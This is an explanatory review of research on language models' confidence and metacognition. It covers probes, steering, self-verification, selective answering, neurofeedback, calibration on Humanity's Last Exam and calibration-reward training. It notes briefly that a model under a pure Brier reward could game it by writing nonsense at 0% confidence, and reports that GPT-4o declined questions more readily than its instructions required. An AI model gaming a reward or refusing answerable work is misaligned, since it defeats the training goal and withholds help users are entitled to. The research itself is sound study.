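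Steering the ten strongest components away from high confidence reduced Llama's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020. This is good evidence that the components raise the ratings. It is not good evidence that the corrected ratings reflect the model's processing better, because ECE also falls if an intervention pushes every rating toward the model's average accuracy. Platt scaling, which only adjusts the finished scores, reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008 on half of the same questions.

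### From internal signal to stated number

Small models may state almost the same high confidence for every answer even when their activations separate right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% correctly but stated near-maximal confidence for 97.7% of its answers.

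| Source of the confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Linear probe at the last answer token, last layer | 0.805 |
| Linear probe at the last answer token, middle layer | 0.837 |

The probe had an advantage because Cacioli trained it on 2,000 other trivia questions whose answers he had marked right or wrong. But the entropy score needed no training and also did much better than the stated percentage. The prompt asked only for an answer and a percentage, and other formats might do better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that verbal confidence changes with how a prompt asks for it, and recommends against relying on it alone.

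How often Qwen3-4B overstated its certainty depended heavily on the answer format. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the model short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. If the puzzle rules out one box, the pencil might be in either of the others. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence with words such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a rating from 1 to 5.

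They then identified 20 internal features (recurring patterns of activation) that push the model toward words like "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences and 30 of 82 errors where the model should have answered "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical ratings. So a signal that controls how the model hedges in words barely affects the number it states. Part of the difference may come from the question, because a rating of 5 could also mean that the model is certain the puzzle has no definite answer. The uncertainty here is also about the pencil, not about whether the model has made a mistake.

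Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, go further and claim that models already have well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to express it. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on activations from before the answer predicted the model's accuracy on each question over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, and their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular).

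Two signals can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The probes' directions are perpendicular, but their outputs are identical. Because a single direction can mislead, Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions. These were about as far apart as random groups, with average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, but angles between groups have the same limitation. The poor match between stated confidence and accuracy is better evidence of a gap than the geometry.

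Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect may therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from the reasoning.

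To correct this, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question, then steered the model until its stated confidence matched the target. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of Mistral-7B from 35.1% to 3.3% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.0% to 10.7%. A model's stated confidence can therefore convey the probe's estimate. Describing this as the model reporting what it knew is misleading, however, because the researchers trained the probe on a record of the model's successes and failures, much like a confidence head. Yax and colleagues found that scores trained this way often stop following accuracy on unfamiliar topics.

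The gap also appears in reasoning models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that even extensive prompt engineering has failed to make the decisiveness of models' writing match their internal confidence, and extends the study of this mismatch to reasoning models.

What we could learn about a model from a better confidence report depends on what the internal signal measures. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a baseline that used only the prompt largely matched probes of the model's activations on factual questions. Much of what the probes detected could therefore have been the question's difficulty, which an outsider could estimate without the activations.

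## Can a model use its confidence to catch errors and decide when to answer?

A confidence rating that has no effect on a model's behavior is what Nelson and Narens called "spylike". Researchers have looked for effects of confidence on behavior both after a model answers, when it could withdraw a mistake, and before, when it could decline to answer.

### Answer, verify, correct

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B in three steps. The model first answered a trivia question in a few words, without reasoning, and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it received the question and its own answer, and had to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. In a third prompt, it received the question, the answer and the verdict, and had to state what it believed the correct answer to be. The model always output its most likely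 token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

Accuracy on 7,227 questions rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's verdicts were mostly Y, confirming 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It output N for 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers, fewer than a third, and for only about 110 of its roughly 5,460 right ones, so more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong.

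Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could not do this, because it always rates its own answer highest. But on an open-ended question, such a system could output N because even its best answer has a low probability. The case for a second evaluation therefore depends on whether the answer's probability predicts the verdict, and among wrong answers it doesn't.

| Predictor of whether Gemma rejects a wrong answer | AUROC |
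|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.48 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe on the activations at the newline after the answer | 0.96 or 0.89 |

The paper reports the probe's AUROC as 0.958 in its tables but 0.892 beside a plot of the probe's scores, and does not explain the difference. The plot may show a probe trained on both right and wrong answers, while the tables may show one trained only on wrong answers. The paper also gives two AUROCs for each of the other predictors, 0.481 and 0.530 for log-probability and 0.737 and 0.703 for verbal confidence. Either way, the probe scores highest, followed by verbal confidence and then log-probability.

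The probe's high score reflects how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is right. Its output at the newline had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model then favored Y over N, so Gemma had apparently almost settled its verdict before the prompt asked for one. The output's correlation with whether the answer was right was only 0.46. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the activations contain more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. That may be true, but a probe that predicts the verdicts almost perfectly also reproduces Gemma's mistakes, including its acceptance of many wrong answers.

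Still, the verdicts seem to add information to log-probability. Suppose 100 answers have the same log-probability and half are wrong. Gemma should reject about 16 of the 50 wrong answers, since log-probability does not affect which wrong answers it rejects. If it rejects right answers at its usual rate of 2%, it will reject one of the 50 right answers. A rejected answer then has a 16/17, or 94%, chance of being wrong, compared with 50% based on log-probability alone. This is better evidence of independence than the verbal ratings on multiple-choice questions provided.

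However, log-probability is an imperfect measure of the decision's strength because it depends on phrasing. Suppose that in 20 attempts at each of two questions, Gemma gives the same wrong answer 19 times to the first, but gives its most common wrong answer to the second only six times. If it accepts the first error and rejects the second, its verdicts follow output consistency, which is a first-order signal. The researchers collected 20 random answers to each question, but they used them to measure how often Gemma was right, not how often it repeated itself, so both errors could have the same score of zero. Counting the repetitions in those samples, with different phrasings of one answer grouped together, would test whether consistency explains the verdicts.

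### Where the corrections come from

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had confirmed. About a third of the changes in each group produced the right answer. Because Gemma had confirmed so many of its errors, 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed came from the confirmed group. If the changes succeeded equally often in both groups, more than a third of the corrections were to answers that Gemma had not identified as wrong.

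The format of the second answer may explain some of the improvement. First answers were usually one to three tokens long, and the prompt forbade reasoning. Second answers were often long, with reasoning and hedging, so the model had more room to work them out. The grading of second answers was also less certain. GPT-4o, which graded all the answers, agreed with exact string matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones. String matching may well be the less accurate method for long answers, but the disagreement is large compared with a gain of 3.7 points. If the researchers had also given the model a second, longer attempt without a verdict, the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from detecting errors.

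The activations at the newline also weakly predicted which changes to wrong answers would succeed (AUROC 0.61). Verbal confidence (0.52) and the strength of the verdict (0.53) were barely better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error, but an AUROC of 0.61 is weak evidence for this on trivia. A baseline that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the correctness of second answers with an AUROC of 0.585, although it is unclear from the paper whether this baseline was tested on the same set of answers.

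The result was much stronger (0.86) on MNLI, a test in which the model labels the logical relation between two sentences. But a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.55 on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI scored 0.48 on trivia. The activations therefore do not seem to contain a general signal that a better answer is available, at least not one that a linear probe trained on one task can detect in another.

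The researchers used patching again, this time on the verification prompt, to test whether the activations at the newline cause the verdicts. They scored the verdicts by d′, which is 0 at chance.

| Condition | d′ |
|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 1.17 |
| Answer erased | 0.09 |
| Answer erased, its last token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Answer erased, newline restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Answer erased, token after the newline restored | no recovery at any layer |

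Restoring the newline's activation recovered 74% of the lost ability, so the information there is enough to support error detection. It is not necessary, because replacing that activation with an average had no noticeable effect when everything else was intact. Replacing the activation of the answer's last token at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31, so the two positions evidently carry some of the same information. Probes could also predict the verdict from the token after the newline, which is another case of a probe decoding information that the model doesn't use.

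Qwen 2.5 7B gave broadly similar results, except that erasing the answer lowered its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. It kept more than half of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even with no information about what the answer was. Kumaran and colleagues think the model can tell how hard a question is from the question itself. Much of what looks like error detection in Qwen may therefore be recognition of difficult questions, as Perner suspected of the monkeys.

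The researchers also suggest that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, have learned to act on this signal partway through a chain, which makes them backtrack. This is a hypothesis, since neither Gemma nor Qwen wrote out its reasoning before the first answer in these experiments. Backtracking alone would be weak evidence for it, because a model could learn to write "wait, let me check" where such phrases usually help, without any internal sign that it has made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their errors while reflecting on them. Testing the hypothesis would require raising or lowering the signal mid-chain and counting how often the model backtracks.

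### Wrong answers that the model did not give

A model that detects its own errors may be monitoring itself, or it may be checking whether an answer fits a question, regardless of who gave the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested these two explanations with 1,929 of the trivia questions. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each question: a plausible one, a clearly wrong one on the same topic, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer".

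| Answer that Gemma judged | Share of wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 31% | 2.57 |
| Clearly wrong answer on the topic | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated answer | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma detected other sources' errors better than its own, and the less plausible those errors were, the more easily it detected them. A general check of how well an answer fits its question would explain all four rows. Such a check could be independent of the process that produced the answer, like a second opinion from the doctor's colleague. But it is not self-specific, because it works on anyone's answers and another model could run it on Gemma's.

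Kumaran and colleagues could reasonably reply that the comparison is unfair. Gemma's own errors are the wrong answers it rated most plausible, and they occur only on questions it got wrong, whereas GPT-4o's wrong answers appeared on every question, including the majority that Gemma could answer. A model that can name Canberra as the capital of Australia will easily reject "Sydney", but a model that gave "Sydney" as its own answer has no such advantage. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, its replacement was right 83 to 89% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues attribute Gemma's tendency to accept its own errors to the difficulty of judging them.

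This reply answers an objection to the claim that the model has special access to its own errors, but it isn't evidence for the claim. Evidence would have to come from comparing errors that are equally plausible. A researcher could take questions that both Gemma and a second model of similar accuracy get wrong, then have each model judge its own answers and the other's. If each model were better at spotting its own errors, the result would be hard to explain by plausibility alone.

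Labeling an answer "your answer" does not seem to help Gemma judge it either. In this experiment Gemma also judged its own answers, apparently under the neutral label, and accepted 59% of the wrong ones. In the main experiment, where the prompt labeled the answers as its own, it accepted 68% of the wrong ones, and its d′ was slightly lower (1.67). The questions were not all the same, so the difference may be accidental. If the difference is real, telling Gemma that an answer was its own made it more lenient without making it more accurate.

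### Declining to answer

Selective prediction is the usual way to make a network decline to answer. Outside code compares a confidence score with a threshold and withholds the answer if the score is too low. Engineers measure the result by coverage, the share of questions answered, and by accuracy on those questions. With a threshold of 0.8, System B from the worked example of 100 answers would have a coverage of 60% and an accuracy of 97%. The code can use any confidence score, including a rescaled softmax probability, and the network itself never uses the score.

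*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether language models apply a confidence threshold of their own. In the first of its four phases, GPT-4o answered 1,000 difficult four-choice factual questions, without being allowed to decline, and got 63.7% right. To measure its confidence, the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled by a fitted temperature, and separately asked the model for a verbal confidence rating.

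The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. Its confidence from the first phase predicted when it would decline. If C is that confidence in percent, the fitted rule for a question of average difficulty is approximately

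P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − 77) / 20))

At 77% confidence, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline. It still declines about 27% of the time at 97% confidence, and 73% of the time at 57%, so the shift from declining to answering is gradual. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. Difficulty here means how often GPT-4o answered correctly over 20 runs with the options in different positions. Questions that GPT-4o confidently gets wrong count as difficult by this measure, but its confidence is high, so the finding also implies that it tends to answer them when it should decline.

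The gain in accuracy from 63.7% to 69.1% is small for a model that skipped more than half of the questions. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's rescaled probabilities. If the scores follow bell curves and outside code had kept only the 43.4% of answers with the highest scores, about 94% of those answers would have been correct, or about 82% with an AUROC of 0.75. When the model itself decides which questions to skip, it therefore leaves much of the information in its output probabilities unused, at least with this prompt.

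Another, simpler explanation for the link between confidence and declining is that the option to decline appears beside the four answers, so its token competes with theirs in the softmax. Suppose the token for declining always has a logit of 1.5. The model answers if the best answer has a logit of 2 and declines if it has a logit of 1.2. The model would only be choosing the option with the highest logit, but it would appear to be applying a confidence threshold. Hampton's rules for animal experiments exclude this kind of competition.

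### Changing the confidence and changing the threshold

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence affects how often it declines to answer. They derived a direction for high confidence much as in the steering experiment on verbal ratings, but they contrasted 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining with 25 on which the preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma declined 28.2% of the time without steering. Steering it as far as possible toward low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and steering it toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

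These effects are large, but the direction does not isolate confidence. The researchers selected questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of declining, so the direction partly represents a preference against declining. Adding it should therefore make the model decline less often. In the experiment's defense, the two groups of questions differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of declining (0.12 against 0.27). A direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma could not decline, would give a cleaner test.

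The paper also estimates that 67% of the steering effect came through a shift of probability from declining to the answers, and 26% through a change in the rule that links confidence to declining. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma declines whenever the fifth option has the highest probability. Measuring how much probability moved away from that option is therefore nearly the same as measuring whether Gemma declines.

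In the fourth phase, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The model declined more often as T rose, and its confidence from the first phase had about as much influence as the threshold. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline is approximately

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

| Confidence C | T₅₀ if the model followed the instruction | Fitted T₅₀ |
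|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o declined much more readily than its instructions required. At 80% confidence and a 60% threshold, it should answer, but the fitted rule predicts it would decline about 61% of the time. It also gave its own confidence 1.8 times as much weight as the stated threshold. This ratio was 1.49 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma.

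Whether a model declined at all depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma almost never did with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline most reliably when the threshold was 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how models decline when a prompt gets them to, but provide little evidence of how often they would decline in ordinary use. Code outside the model avoids this problem because it applies the threshold an engineer chose, however the prompt is worded.

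In all four models, the verbal ratings helped predict when a model would decline even after the analysis accounted for the output probabilities, which competition among the options cannot easily explain. The researchers read this as a sign that a second-order evaluation contributes to the decision. But the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, activations just before the answer contained no further information about correctness that helped predict declining (AUROC 0.51). The ratings' extra predictive power could come from a general inclination to commit to an answer, which would affect both the rating and the choice without giving the model any new information about whether it is right.

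### Two games without ratings

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models without asking them to rate their confidence, an approach inspired by the experiments on animals. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt shows earlier questions with the teammate's results so that the model can judge the teammate's ability. Ackerman had already given each model the same questions without a teammate, so he could test whether it kept the questions it could answer and delegated the others.

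He first controlled for the question's surface features, such as its topic, length and difficulty for people. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This last control comes close to addressing Perner's objection, because it separates how hard a question is for people from how hard it is for the model. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between getting a question right before the game and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3. Choosing to answer correlated more strongly with how concentrated the model's earlier answer probabilities had been, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. So the models' choices followed their consistency more closely than their accuracy, as the trained confidence scores did on unfamiliar topics.

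A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the choices, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. Surface cues often mattered as much or more, and nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

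To test whether the token for delegating simply competes with the tokens for possible answers, Ackerman ran a version in which the model outputs only its decision to answer or delegate. Models could succeed at that too, which makes competition in the final softmax a less likely explanation. But the model might still compute an answer internally and base its decision on the strength of that answer. The game is therefore better evidence that models use a confidence signal than that this signal is independent of the process that produces the answer.

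His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question that it has answered before and learns that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would say and then choose something else. Since models also change answers when a prompt merely changes its wording, Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the prompt claims that the first response "was lost in transmission". He scored each model by

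lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The best models had a lift of about 0.5. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) showed a clear lift on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Ackerman could not explain this lift by random guessing, implausible choices or added noise. When these models changed an answer, they tended to pick what had been their second choice.

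This ability is specific to the model itself in a way that error detection in Gemma may not be, because the prompt never reveals the answer the model has to avoid. It fits the finding that models predict themselves best when they need only their own answer, not the correct one. But the models were more likely to change uncertain answers than firm ones, whereas a person who could foresee her answer would find the firm ones easiest to avoid. A possible explanation is that the warning lowers the probability of the model's top option by a limited amount, which changes the answer only when another option is nearly as probable.

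The newest models in the study date from August 2025. Later models generally did better than earlier ones in both games, so models released since then may have stronger abilities than those the study measured.

### Feedback from a model's own activations

Confidence is only one internal signal that a model might monitor or control. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a method in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers gave language models up to several hundred sentences about moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's own activations as it processed the sentence, measured along one direction the researchers had chosen, rather than on a human judge.

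In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. It improved with more examples, especially when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, but it stayed well below an ideal observer of the activations. In the control tasks, the prompt told the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. The researchers measured control by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations under the two instructions divided by their standard deviation. When the model could write its own sentence, control was stronger in larger models and deeper layers. When the researchers supplied the sentence, control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

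A model that writes its own sentence can succeed without any access to its activations. If sentences about helping people have label 1 and sentences about stealing have label 0, the model can infer the pattern from the text and write another sentence about helping people, which will produce the right activations. An outsider who read the examples could do the same. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own words can produce the activations directly, so they also tested sentences supplied to the model. Even then, an instruction to imitate the moral examples could affect how the model processes the text that follows.

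*In-Context Neurofeedback* closes this loophole by hiding what the score measures. The model must output the same neutral sentence 50 times, and after each output it receives only a number to maximize. In one condition the score rises as the model's activations become more positive in sentiment, in another as they become more negative, and in a third it is random. A model that can control its activations should move them in opposite directions in the first two conditions. On the sentiment sentences, the activations drifted toward positive in all three conditions. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

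This test is hard, so failing it does not show that a model lacks all control. The model has to discover an unknown direction from single numerical scores, without training, while its output stays fixed. People in comparable experiments can try out different thoughts between scores. The failure still weakens Ji-An and colleagues' conclusion, because the apparent control largely disappears once the text no longer reveals the target.

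A follow-up, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), separates three explanations for why a score might rise. The conversation may reveal which sentences score well, the tested model may use access to its own activations to select sentences, or it may change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. When a different model writes the sentences, the tested model cannot be selecting them, so only the other two explanations remain. This design uses the same logic as the experiment with GPT-4o's wrong answers, but it could separate a general skill from privileged access more clearly because it measures the tested model's own activations.

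Researchers can also change a model's internal state and see whether its reports follow. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's reports of which of its beliefs is dominant shift when its activations are changed, and calls this preliminary evidence of monitoring. The shift rules out reports that depend only on the surface of the examples, but any output of a network depends on its activations. If an intervention makes a model lean toward "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, its report of what it believes could change because it now computes a different answer, not because it monitors its beliefs.

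None of these neurofeedback experiments used confidence as the target, though Ji-An and colleagues name confidence judgments as a next step. Such an experiment could keep the question and answer fixed, reward activations along a direction for high confidence, and then let the model withdraw the answer. If the reward changed how often the model withdrew its answer, and a second model reading the same conversation could not predict the change, the result would be evidence about both use and self-specificity.

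## How far can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Most people who use a language model see only an answer and perhaps a confidence percentage, and they need to know how often answers with that percentage are right.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Its measure is a variant of the ECE that squares the gap in each bin:

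RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. System B, from the worked example of 100 answers, has an ECE of 0.16 and an RMS error of 0.20.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures of May 1, 2026. The last column below is the sum of the other two, and shows the confidence that would produce the same error if a model stated it for every answer.

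| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 points | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 points | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 points | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 points | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 points | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 points | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 points | 84% |

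All eight models are badly overconfident on this exam. The stronger models have smaller errors, but this doesn't show that they are better at judging their own answers. A model that stated 85% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 81 points if it were as accurate as Nova Pro, and about 39 points if it were as accurate as Gemini.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from February 18, when GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 32% and a calibration error of 49 points. GPT-5.4 Pro was 13 points more accurate and its error was 11 points smaller, which is roughly what would happen if OpenAI's models had learned more answers and kept stating the same confidence. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, scores 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. At that accuracy, a model that stated 85% confidence in every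 answer would have an error of only about 30 points. An AUROC for each model would be more informative.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the exam. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one counts as overconfident. The Center for AI Safety has since been correcting the questions in a separate edition, which it last updated on September 17, 2026, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

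The exam is also close to a worst case. Liu and colleagues note that small models tend to be overconfident on all tasks, while larger ones are overconfident mainly on difficult ones. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, was much worse calibrated on harder questions. It answered 73% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly, with an ECE of 0.18, but only 7% of the more obscure questions in SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.66. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell only from about 91% to 73%, while its accuracy fell by 66 points.

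### A reward for honest percentages

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model had good grounds for, and stated confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence and named the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

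R = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability. If p is 0.6, the average score is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.24 for 95% and 0.27 for 30%.

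The model must also choose which answer to give. If it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, so the model gains nothing by giving answers it can easily tell are wrong. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, the model could avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

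Some scoring rules favor deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. If the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Deliberate nonsense with 0% confidence earns 0, so it scores higher until the honest answer's chance of being right reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

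An answer is either right or wrong, so the "true probability" a model can aim for is its accuracy within each group of answers that it can distinguish from the others. If it cannot tell any of its answers apart and is right 70% of the time, it does best by stating 70% every time, like System A, and earns 0.49 on average. A recalibrated System B, which states 97% on 60 answers and 30% on the other 40, earns 0.60. The reward therefore favors discrimination as well as calibration. But this incentive may not be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that limited data, imperfect optimization and changes in the questions can all spoil calibration, so developers still have to check it on held-out data.

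Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs of a supplied text. They removed one of the needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. They then tested the model on new questions of this type and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
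|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Model rewarded only for correctness, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, probability of its answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR model, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. The RLCR model got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, compared with 63.0% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Calibration improved greatly on familiar questions but much less on the other sets. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. On the other sets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers when it answered the same question repeatedly, so the percentages added up to more than 100%.

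Good confidence on HotpotQA doesn't require much self-knowledge. A model can learn to state low confidence when the text lacks a paragraph it needs, which anyone reading the prompt could also notice. The separate classifier, another copy of the base model that read only the question and the written solution, did nearly as well on these questions. It did clearly worse on the other sets, which might mean that the RLCR model uses information about its own processing that isn't available from the text. However, the classifier judged a different model's answers, and Damani and colleagues offer two further explanations. The RLCR model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its confidence had to adjust as its accuracy changed during training, which may have made what it learned more robust.

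The written analysis improves calibration somewhat. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When the model rewarded only for correctness had to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence ratings are rather uninformative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training with an equivalent reward gave a Qwen model a very low ECE, but mainly by making it state low confidence most of the time. A Llama model trained the same way used a wider range of confidence values.

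### Teaching the number directly

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune a model on examples that include suitable confidence percentages. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled ten answers to each training question and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers that appeared in eight of ten samples were right 60% of the time, the model learned to give such an answer with about 60% confidence.

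GPT-4.1-mini's confidence estimates improved a great deal on new questions from the training domains. On grade-school mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the gain did not come from its answers becoming easier to judge.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version to compare two questions and choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly, and a third version on both tasks. They tested all three on single-answer ratings in unfamiliar domains:

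| Test questions | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

(The first number in each cell is the AUROC and the second is the ECE.)

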